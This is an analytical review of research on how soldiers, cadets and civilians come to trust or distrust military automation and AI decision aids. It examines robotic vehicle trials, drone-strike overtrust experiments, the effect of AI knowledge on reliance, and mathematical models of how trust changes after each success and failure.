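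In discussions after each exercise, the soldiers hinted at why, mentioning safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues think it also mattered that the systems may have given too little indication of what was wrong when they failed. Without that information, a soldier whose screen goes blank can't tell whether the cause is a loose cable or a basic design flaw. Assuming the worst is reasonable for somebody about to fire live ammunition, but it leads him to distrust a sound machine with a loose cable as much as one with a basic design flaw.

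The soldiers at Fort Carson were new to the robotic vehicles, and the vehicles themselves were also early in their development. In the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, Major Cory Wallace says the second phase of the trials is meant to expose the prototypes' vulnerabilities so that the Army can fix them before it brings the final version into service, in 2028 at the earliest. Soldiers in such trials use the machine before its faults are fixed, and finding those faults is part of their job. A unit that receives the finished vehicle will be just as new to it but should have less to complain about. Studies of prototypes therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary units would distrust a machine at first, although a bad reputation from the trials could reach those units before the improved vehicle does.

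### High expectations of machines

Experiments with civilians suggest that people often begin by expecting too much of automation. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments in 2002 in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma did a visual detection task, some with an automated aid and some with a human one. Students about to work with the automated aid predicted it would make about 14 errors in 200 trials. Those about to work with a human predicted about 46.

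Such high expectations are easy to disappoint. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 20 errors in 200 trials. The students expected more than 40 errors from a person but fewer than 20 from a machine, so they may count the aid as a failure.

Dzindolet and colleagues described this kind of disappointment in a second paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army base, and used an automated aid to help decide whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

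Soldiers who reacted like these students would have produced ratings like those from Fort Carson. One operator might start with high hopes for the robot, see a display fail in the first week and rate the robot 1 in the third. Another might give the same rating after being wary of the robot since first hearing about it. The first operator's rating would reflect dynamic learned trust, while the second's would reflect disposition or the robot's reputation. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only if they had also collected ratings before the first drive.

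High trust at the start does not guarantee reliance either, since the students in the 2002 study were more likely to underuse the aid they preferred. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) reports a similar neglect of good advice in research by Army scientists, and compares it to leaving the satnav off because you are sure you know the way home. Early scepticism may therefore describe how people use automation better than it describes their opinion of it.

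### Deference to random advice

In some conditions, people readily defer to a machine, even about whether to kill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine directing armed drones. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

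A robot then agreed or disagreed. The participant could keep or change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. There were 12 of these trials. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed in half of the trials whether or not the participant was right. The participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

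Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment once with students in a laboratory and once with American adults online.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed course on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

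The last row counts cases in which a participant first identified enemies but held fire, or first identified civilians but fired. After a disagreement, the adults who took part online were right less than half the time.

Holbrook and colleagues encouraged participants to take the task seriously by showing them pictures of children and of the damage done by drone strikes. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at all would not prevent harm. Fear of killing civilians had some influence, since participants changed their minds less readily when they had first identified the people on the ground as allies than when they had identified them as enemies. But this fear was not enough to make them ignore the robot.

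Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fits the usual definition because a robot that guesses deserves no trust. But participants would have had difficulty detecting that the robot was guessing. If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time, a robot is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about four trials out of 12, compared with six if the robot guesses. Few people would notice two extra disagreements, and even fewer would conclude from them that the robot was guessing.

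If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, changing one's answer would have been sensible, because the robot would have been right in about 78 per cent of the disagreements. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was competent. The adults online rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and people who thought more highly of the robot relative to themselves deferred to it more often. They could judge the robot only by its introduction and manner. Their trust was almost entirely initial learned trust, and 12 rounds of use did not correct it because nobody received any feedback.

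In this respect the experiment is a better test of early trust than the trial at Fort Carson, where the soldiers had already seen the machines break down. But it is a much worse test in another respect, because the photographs contained no clue to who was in the building. Participants could rely only on their memory of a symbol, and a soldier's trained eye would not have helped. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies with military and police participants.

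The participants who gave way were not firmly convinced either. Students who kept their answers had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100. Those who changed their answers had started at 49 and were still at 48 afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot because they had nothing better to go on.

### Which conditions favour distrust or deference

These studies differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between any two of them can't show which difference mattered.

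| Study | Who took part | What they worked with | Had they seen it fail? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | 12 soldiers | Real armed vehicles | Yes | Distrust |
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Mostly US soldiers | Imagined weapons and robots | Not these systems | Acceptance with many conditions |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Students | Detection aid on a screen | Not at first | High trust, then distrust |
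| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online adults | Robot adviser in a simulation | No feedback | Deference |

The best evidence links distrust to visible faults. Dzindolet's students trusted the aid before they saw its errors and distrusted it afterwards, so differences between people can't explain the change. Lushenko's survey of war-college officers also supports this link. The officers rated imaginary systems, which they had never seen fail, and gave even the fully autonomous ones an average of 59 out of 100. Converted to the same scale, the Fort Carson operators' rating of 1.57 is about 10 and the gunners' rating of 3.50 is about 42. The questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive.

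Experts are probably more likely to distrust an autonomous system, or at least to act independently of it, because they can do the task well themselves. In both of Holbrook's experiments, confident participants stuck to their own judgement against the robot's more often than doubtful ones. The Fort Carson crews could drive and shoot by hand, and they did so. But none of these studies compared experts with novices on the same military task. Experts can also be wrongly confident, and an experienced gunner may overrule a good system as a result.

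High stakes make people more careful about one kind of error without necessarily making them trust the machine less. Soldiers in the Army survey demanded near-perfect accuracy where friendly forces and civilians were concerned, but Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine most of the time despite seeing pictures of children. Nobody would have died if those participants were wrong, so the online experiment can't show how people behave when lives are at risk.

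People may be no warier of a real machine than of software on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues gave half of the students a life-sized physical robot and the other half a projection of it, and found no difference in how often the two groups deferred to it. However, the physical robot put nobody at risk and could not visibly fail at its task. The vehicles at Fort Carson could break down or hurt someone in full view of their crews, which is probably what set them apart.

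If that is right, troops are most likely to distrust a machine at first if it is something like an armed vehicle, whose crew are skilled at the job and can see it stall. Analysts using decision-support software to identify targets are most likely to defer to it early on when they are unsure, short of time and unlikely to learn soon whether it was right. An army that prepares only for sceptical troops may persuade vehicle crews to trust their machines more but overlook analysts who already trust their software too much.

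## Does knowing more about AI improve reliance on it?

Knowing more about AI should reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An analyst who knows how image recognition goes wrong and how often it succeeds has reason to check her targeting software without dismissing it. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. A little knowledge could even be worse than none, if it makes people think they understand AI better than they do.

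General knowledge of AI contributes to initial learned trust, because people have this knowledge before they use a particular system. Two experiments with the same design have measured how such knowledge relates to reliance in a military task. Both simulated a decision-support system, and neither involved a weapon.

### The nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and some of the aircraft's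 features were partly or wholly hidden.

After each real answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered its own identification. Participants read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that its testing and training were still under way. After seeing the adviser's identification, they could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

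The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so every adviser was right about half the time, whether it was human or AI, well tested or still in testing. Participants had no reason to expect this.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, using three measures. Familiarity, meaning exposure to AI through the news, friends or work, made up 40% of the score. Experience with programming and with AI applications made up another 40%. The remaining 20% came from two quiz questions about AI, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both fully right. The average score was 0.23.

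### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their experiment and expected AI background to have a nonlinear effect. They estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI, controlling for factors such as age, education, country and practice score. As AI background increases, the estimated likelihood rises and then falls, both for the combined background score and for each of its parts.

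| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn read the curve as three stages of understanding. People who know nothing about AI are averse to it and keep their own answers. Those who know a little become overconfident because they think they understand AI but can't yet see its limits. Those who know a lot rely on it in moderation because they know when to question it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

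The differences are small. Each participant received AI advice in four or five rounds, so the rise from 20 to 25 per cent amounts to about one extra changed answer for every four or five people.

The downward part of the curve also covers few participants. By Horowitz and Kahn's coefficients, the combined curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored 0.313 or less, so the estimated curve only rises for most of the sample. The 16 per cent at the far end is the estimate for a score of 1, but the highest score in the descriptive statistics is 0.86, for which the same coefficients give about 19 per cent. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, and decline above 0.313. Some decline therefore appears in the data as well as in the model, but where it begins is uncertain.

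### Aversion, overconfidence and moderation

Horowitz and Kahn's labels are harder to defend than their curve. The least knowledgeable participants changed their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds, and the most knowledgeable actual participants did so in about 19 per cent. They call the first group averse, which implies that it changed its answers too rarely, but they call the second group moderate even though it changed its answers no more often.

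How often people switched their answers doesn't show which group relied on the AI better, because switching is not in itself a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter standard by which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Two people who switch equally often may differ greatly in how well they do this.

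Switching was also reasonable for many of these participants because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. If there are two options, both mistakes are equally bad, and the person's and adviser's errors are independent, the best policy is to follow whoever is more accurate. Someone who is guessing should therefore follow any algorithm they believe is better than chance. The peak of the curve may include people who did this, and it would be unfair to call them overconfident in AI.

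Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on whether switching improved people's answers. They looked at switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Among participants who had scored below 60 per cent in practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This supports the value of knowledge better than the curve does, but it isn't a pure measure of judgement, because people who start with more wrong answers have more chances to correct one by switching. Someone who is right 40 per cent of the time and switches at random would improve the answer in 60 per cent of such switches.

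The overconfidence in the middle stage is an inference too, because the AI background score measures people's knowledge and experience without comparing them with how well people think they understand AI. Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. A soldier may defer to AI if she overrates her understanding of it, or ignore it if she overrates her ability to identify aircraft, and a beginner could do both.

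Researchers also disagree about whether the least knowledgeable people are the wariest. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several countries and six further studies that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. They attribute this to a sense that AI is magical. This finding may conflict with the curve less than it seems to, because being open to a product differs from changing an answer on its advice. They also note that the link depends on whether a task seems to need distinctly human qualities. Matching the shape of a wing probably doesn't seem to need them.

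### Different people, not different stages

Horowitz and Kahn questioned each participant about AI only once, so their curve compares people who knew different amounts rather than following anyone as they learned. The experiment therefore can't show whether a recruit would begin to trust AI too much after a first course and trust it less after a second, as the word "stages" suggests.

The same curve could appear even if no individual's reliance changed. Suppose that people who dislike computers avoid AI and its advice, people who enjoy gadgets read about AI and follow its advice, and professional programmers are careful by temperament and check everything. Reliance would then rise and fall across the groups as AI background increased, yet teaching the first group about AI might not change its behaviour. Adjusting for age and education removes some of the differences between groups, but not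 those in temperament. To show that individuals change, a study has to measure the same people repeatedly.

Experiments that teach people about AI come closer to testing whether this knowledge improves reliance, and early results from civilians are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that instruction improved the advice people got from a chatbot but did not keep their own errors out of it.

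### West Point cadets and the young public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country data who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

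Officers who prepare for fast-moving battles might hand decisions to a machine too readily, but West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its responsible use, which might make them more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than young members of the public. On a revised version of the AI background score that gives the quiz more weight, cadets averaged 0.41 and the young public averaged 0.25.

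The cadets were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but they were more cautious about it. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching rates, one in their descriptive tables and a lower one in their text.

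| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switching, descriptive tables | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Switching, text | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| After AI advice (text) | 0.121 | 0.065 |
| After human advice (text) | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Well-tested adviser (text) | 0.117 | 0.085 |
| Adviser still in testing (text) | 0.114 | 0.046 |

In the descriptive tables, the public changed their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice, and cadets in 14 per cent. The rates in the text are about half as high, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely reason is that they divided the switches after each type of advice by all rounds with advice, rather than by the rounds with that type alone. The public's rates for AI and human advice, 12.1 and 11.1 per cent, add up to about 23 per cent, as in the table. The cadets' rates add up to 13 per cent, slightly below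 the table's 14. If this explanation is correct, cadets changed their answers in about 17 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 9 per cent of rounds with one still in testing. The comparison between groups hardly changes, because each type of advice was about equally common.

Even the higher rates understate how often people switched when the advice contradicted them, because they include rounds in which it agreed with their first answer and gave them no reason to switch. Advice that was right half the time contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If people changed their minds only when contradicted, the public switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements and cadets in about 28 per cent. Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory to rely on, deferred to their robot more often than either group.

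### Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

To find out whether the switches were mistakes, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

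Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The percentages look low because they seem to include rounds in which there was no wrong advice to follow. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent.

The true gap is probably wider, because wrong advice can't mislead a participant who has already given the same wrong answer. If each group was as accurate in these rounds as during practice, the public began with the right answer about half the time and cadets about three-quarters of the time. On that assumption, the public abandoned about 35 per cent of its right answers after wrong advice, and cadets about 11 per cent.

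The figures on rejected advice are much less informative. About half of the public's 1,592 rounds, or roughly 796, should have contained correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of them as rejections. That would mean people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe. The count apparently includes rounds in which participants started with the right answer and kept it.

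If every unchanged answer counts as aversion, two groups can appear equally averse even when one rejects far more corrections. For example, two groups might each receive right advice 100 times. The first starts with 77 right answers and corrects 11 of its 23 errors, and the second starts with 52 and corrects 11 of its 48. Both fail to switch 89 times, but the first rejects about half of the corrections it is offered and the second more than three-quarters. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as averse to the algorithm as the public was, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their counts support neither conclusion. They do acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are sure of it, without distrusting the AI.

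### Why did the cadets do better?

Knowledge of AI may not be what protected the West Point cadets from following wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues compared participants who had received wrong advice, AI background did not predict who would follow it. Being in the West Point group still predicted this after they adjusted for AI background, practice score, attitudes to AI, age and sex. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more of it should have made fewer of these errors. However, the analysis tested only for a steady effect, so it would have missed one that rises and then falls.

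The nine-country curve doesn't explain the cadets' advantage either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along it, towards good calibration, but their score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, where switching should be most common. Giving the quiz its original weight lowers the score only to about 0.39. The cadets lie past the peak only on the unadjusted averages. The fitted curve predicts switching in about 25 per cent of rounds for cadets and about 24 per cent for the young public, but the cadets actually switched in 14 per cent.

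Skill at the task is a more likely explanation. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while young members of the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. A person who can see that an aircraft is hostile doesn't need to know anything about AI to notice that the algorithm has identified it as friendly. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from the military personnel who would do such a job, but on this evidence future officers may be much better at it.

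Skill could also explain the cadets' response to testing. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested (0.085 against 0.046), while the young public made almost no distinction. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time should follow only advisers that are more accurate than that, so testing matters more to her than to someone who is right 52 per cent of the time, since almost any adviser would be more accurate than the latter. Similarly, in the nine-country data, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing, while those with low scores treated the two alike.

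The adjustment for practice score does not rule this explanation out. The practice was only five rounds with no time limit, so the score is a crude measure of skill. Skilled people also start with more right answers, which gives them more chances to be misled by wrong advice, but they are better at resisting it. These opposite effects on how often people follow wrong advice may cancel out and make skill look unimportant.

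The cadets and the public may also have differed in effort. Cadets expect to use such tools in their careers, while some members of the public may have clicked through an online survey without studying the guide. Poor concentration would explain both the public's near-random practice scores and their failure to distinguish between advisers.

The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT appeared after the public had answered, and by 2025 many students had probably seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer. Civilian students surveyed in 2025 might have been warier too. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background reflects the later date, but reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but it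 doesn't address whether people's willingness to take a machine's advice had changed. The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The public came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, while the cadets were 72 per cent male.

West Point's teaching may have had an effect, but the experiment did not compare cadets before and after it, or cadets who received it with cadets who didn't. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the findings. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the training was responsible. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so even if it works, most soldiers have not had it.

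### Knowing about a particular system

Knowledge of the system at hand may matter more than knowledge of AI in general. As a small example, the cadets changed their behaviour after reading one sentence about the adviser's testing, but their background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. People also vary in how willing they are to use such information. In the nine-country experiment, the description of the AI's testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI and substantially more to those with above-average trust.

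*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a larger military sample of 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments used a rebuilt version of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and little sign of the automation bias that critics fear. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. From such explanations, users learn about the specific recommendation they are considering, which a general course on AI cannot teach them.

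Information about a system helps only if it is true. In the aircraft experiments, the extensively tested adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets who favoured it gained no accuracy. Their response was still sensible, since testing is usually some evidence of reliability. But an officer who judges a targeting aid by its test record needs to know who ran the tests and whether the conditions resembled those she faces.

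## How does trust change after each success and failure?

An officer forms an expectation of a system from its test record, and each use then confirms or contradicts it. The resulting trust, called dynamic learned trust, develops in a loop. Suppose a gunner expects the automatic mode of his counter-drone gun to hit four out of five drones. After each hit or miss, he revises his expectation, usually by a little. At the next alarm, he decides whether to leave the gun in automatic mode or aim it himself. That decision affects what he learns next, because aiming by hand gives him no evidence about the automatic mode.

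The studies that come closest to measuring how trust changes after each success and failure used simulated factories, cars and surveillance drones, or on-screen decision aids, and none involved firing a weapon.

### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a pioneering 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control each of two pumps and a heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Over three days they did 10 practice trials and 50 real ones, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Lee and Moray made a pump respond inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

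Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials, even after the fault had ended. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model in which trust after a trial depends on the plant's output, whether a fault occurred, and trust after the previous trial. In this model, a fault lowers trust at once, and the lower trust carries over into the next trial.

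Lee and Moray found that operators used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and otherwise took over. The same fault can therefore affect two operators differently. If both rate their trust at 8 and a fault lowers it to 6, an operator whose self-confidence is 7 will switch to manual control, while one whose self-confidence is 4 will leave the automation on. Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. A soldier who practises manual gunnery for a month may stop using an automatic mode that he trusts as much as before.

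In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers. Some of this fit may reflect habit, since an operator who used a controller in one trial is likely to use it in the next. In the third experiment, the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so disposition still influenced their behaviour after they had plenty of experience with the plant.

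### What a failure costs

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single successes and failures in finer detail. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and later tested which ones they recognised. In each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, saw which one a decision aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. After each trial they rated their trust in it on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

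| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, wrong advice lowered trust by about three times as much as right advice raised it.

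The size of the change also depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the advice. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led a participant to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. An air-defence system that labels a friendly aircraft as hostile makes the same error whether or not the crew fires, but on this evidence a crew that holds fire would lose less trust in the system and so learn too little from the near miss. Right advice raised trust more when participants had first got the answer wrong themselves.

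The aid's overall reliability made no detectable difference to how trust changed after each success or failure. People trusted the less reliable aids less by the end because those aids failed more often. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid.

Failures affect trust more than successes do, which researchers usually call negativity bias. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, lists this as one of three established properties of trust. The other two are that trust depends on its previous level and that it tends to stabilise with use.

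However, larger drops in trust after failures do not prove a bias. Suppose somebody judges an aid purely by its record of 8 successes in 10 trials. Another success raises the success rate from 80 to 82 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 73 per cent. The failure has about four times the effect, even though this person counts every trial equally. This happens because a reliable system fails less often than it succeeds, so each failure changes the success rate more.

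The final level of trust is better evidence of bias. Somebody who counted every trial equally should end near the aid's true reliability, but Yang's participants ended 6 to 13 points below it. Even this comparison needs care, because the scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and a person who puts the marker at 57 isn't necessarily predicting that the aid will be right 57 per cent of the time.

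### Guo and Yang's formula

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, combined the three properties in a simple model. With their symbols simplified, it predicts that

trust = (*a* + *w*·*s*) / (*a* + *b* + *w*·*s* + *v*·*f*)

Here *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and *w* and *v* are the weights the person gives to each success and each failure. The values *a* and *b* represent the person's starting attitude, and work like successes and failures imagined before using the system. The starting level of trust is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the larger the sum *a* + *b*, the more experience it takes to change that level.

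Each success raises the fraction by adding *w* to both the top and the bottom, while each failure lowers it by adding *v* to the bottom alone. As the totals grow, each new event changes the fraction less, so trust settles. Guo and Yang model trust as a beta distribution, a spread of possible values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.

After very many uses, *a* and *b* become negligible. If the system succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust tends to

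*r*·*w* / (*r*·*w* + (1 − *r*)·*v*)

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust ends up matching the system's reliability, *r*. If failures have more weight, trust stays below *r* however long the person uses the system.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had flown four simulated surveillance drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first 10 ratings and one new rating every 10 trials. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, OPTIMo. For most participants, Guo and Yang's model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes.

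The model fits well, but it was regularly updated with people's new trust ratings. Its error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every 2 trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25. Guo and Yang also removed information about users' behaviour from the rival models so that all three relied on the drones' performance. They did not compare their model with the simplest forecast, that trust stays at the person's last rating. That forecast might also have done well, since most people's trust settled after the early trials.

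The model also fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the formula; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four people almost always reported very low trust, despite 100 trials with drones that were usually right.

### A sceptic and an enthusiast

In an invented example, a sceptic (*a* = 2, *b* = 8) and an enthusiast (*a* = 8, *b* = 2) use the same system, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. After 20 uses, they have seen 18 successes and 2 failures. If successes and failures count equally, the sceptic's trust is (2 + 18) / (2 + 8 + 18 + 2), or 0.67.

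| | Start | After 20 uses | After 100 uses | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, equal weights | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Enthusiast, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sceptic, failures count triple | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Enthusiast, failures count triple | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If successes and failures count equally, the two users' trust converges with experience to near the system's actual reliability of 0.90. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, their trust still converges, but it stays too low, at 0.75. So agreement among experienced users doesn't prove that they are right about a system.

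By the formula, making up for one failure takes (*v* / *w*) × trust / (1 − trust) successes. When failures have triple weight, that is nine successes at a trust of 0.75. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has nine successes for each failure, so trust settles at 0.75. To hold trust at 0.90, the system would need 27 successes for each failure, a reliability of about 96 per cent.

Giving failures three times the weight of successes is probably too pessimistic. That figure is close to the ratio of losses to gains in Yang's table, but the ratio is partly due to failures being rarer. If participants' trust had settled by the fortieth trial, their final ratings imply that failures had between 1.4 and 2 times the weight of successes. At double weight, trust in the 90 per cent system would approach 0.82.

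Starting attitudes may also last longer than in the example, where a fifth of the original gap remains after 40 uses. Before the trials, Yang's participants answered a questionnaire about their general trust in automation. After 40 trials, those who had scored 10 points higher still reported about 4.5 points more trust in the aid.

A soldier who gives a weapon's failures extra weight when estimating its accuracy, because they can kill the wrong people, counts that harm twice. The harm already raises the standard she sets for the weapon. Suppose she requires 80 per cent accuracy because of it, and the system is 90 per cent accurate. The system meets her standard, but if she has also let the harm lower her estimate of its accuracy to 75 per cent, she leaves it off.

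### Does trust recover?

According to *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, trust is harder to repair than to build. In the formula, trust recovers as successes accumulate, and recovery takes more successes if trust was higher before the failure.

A recent experiment with a simulated car found a quicker recovery than this might suggest. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people watched videos while an automated car drove them on a motorway. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve. The researchers tracked recovery in the 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early. Their trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and recovered fully within the roughly 15-minute drive. They looked at the road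 more as soon as a swerve began, and went back to their videos about as quickly once it ended.

Under the formula, an early failure lowers trust more than a late one. If the enthusiast counts failures triple and the system fails on first use, her trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62. The same failure after 100 uses lowers it by less than 0.02. In Ebinger's experiment, however, trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference well within chance. This was a weak test, because only about eight minutes separated the early and late failures and all the drivers had already done two drives. They had also been told that each drive used a different version of the system, so they may have felt that they were starting afresh.

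Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tracked trust for longer in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Their 45 participants each did five 25-minute simulated drives over 9 to 13 days. Average trust tended to rise during a drive and slip back in the day or two before the next. Both changes became smaller over time, and trust was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. In the last drive, the car failed to react to a barrier across its lane and gave no warning, and trust fell.

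Trust fell slightly between drives, but the formula leaves out these drops because it counts only uses, not the time between them. The drops could matter more for a reservist who sees a weapon twice a year than for a driver who returns within days.

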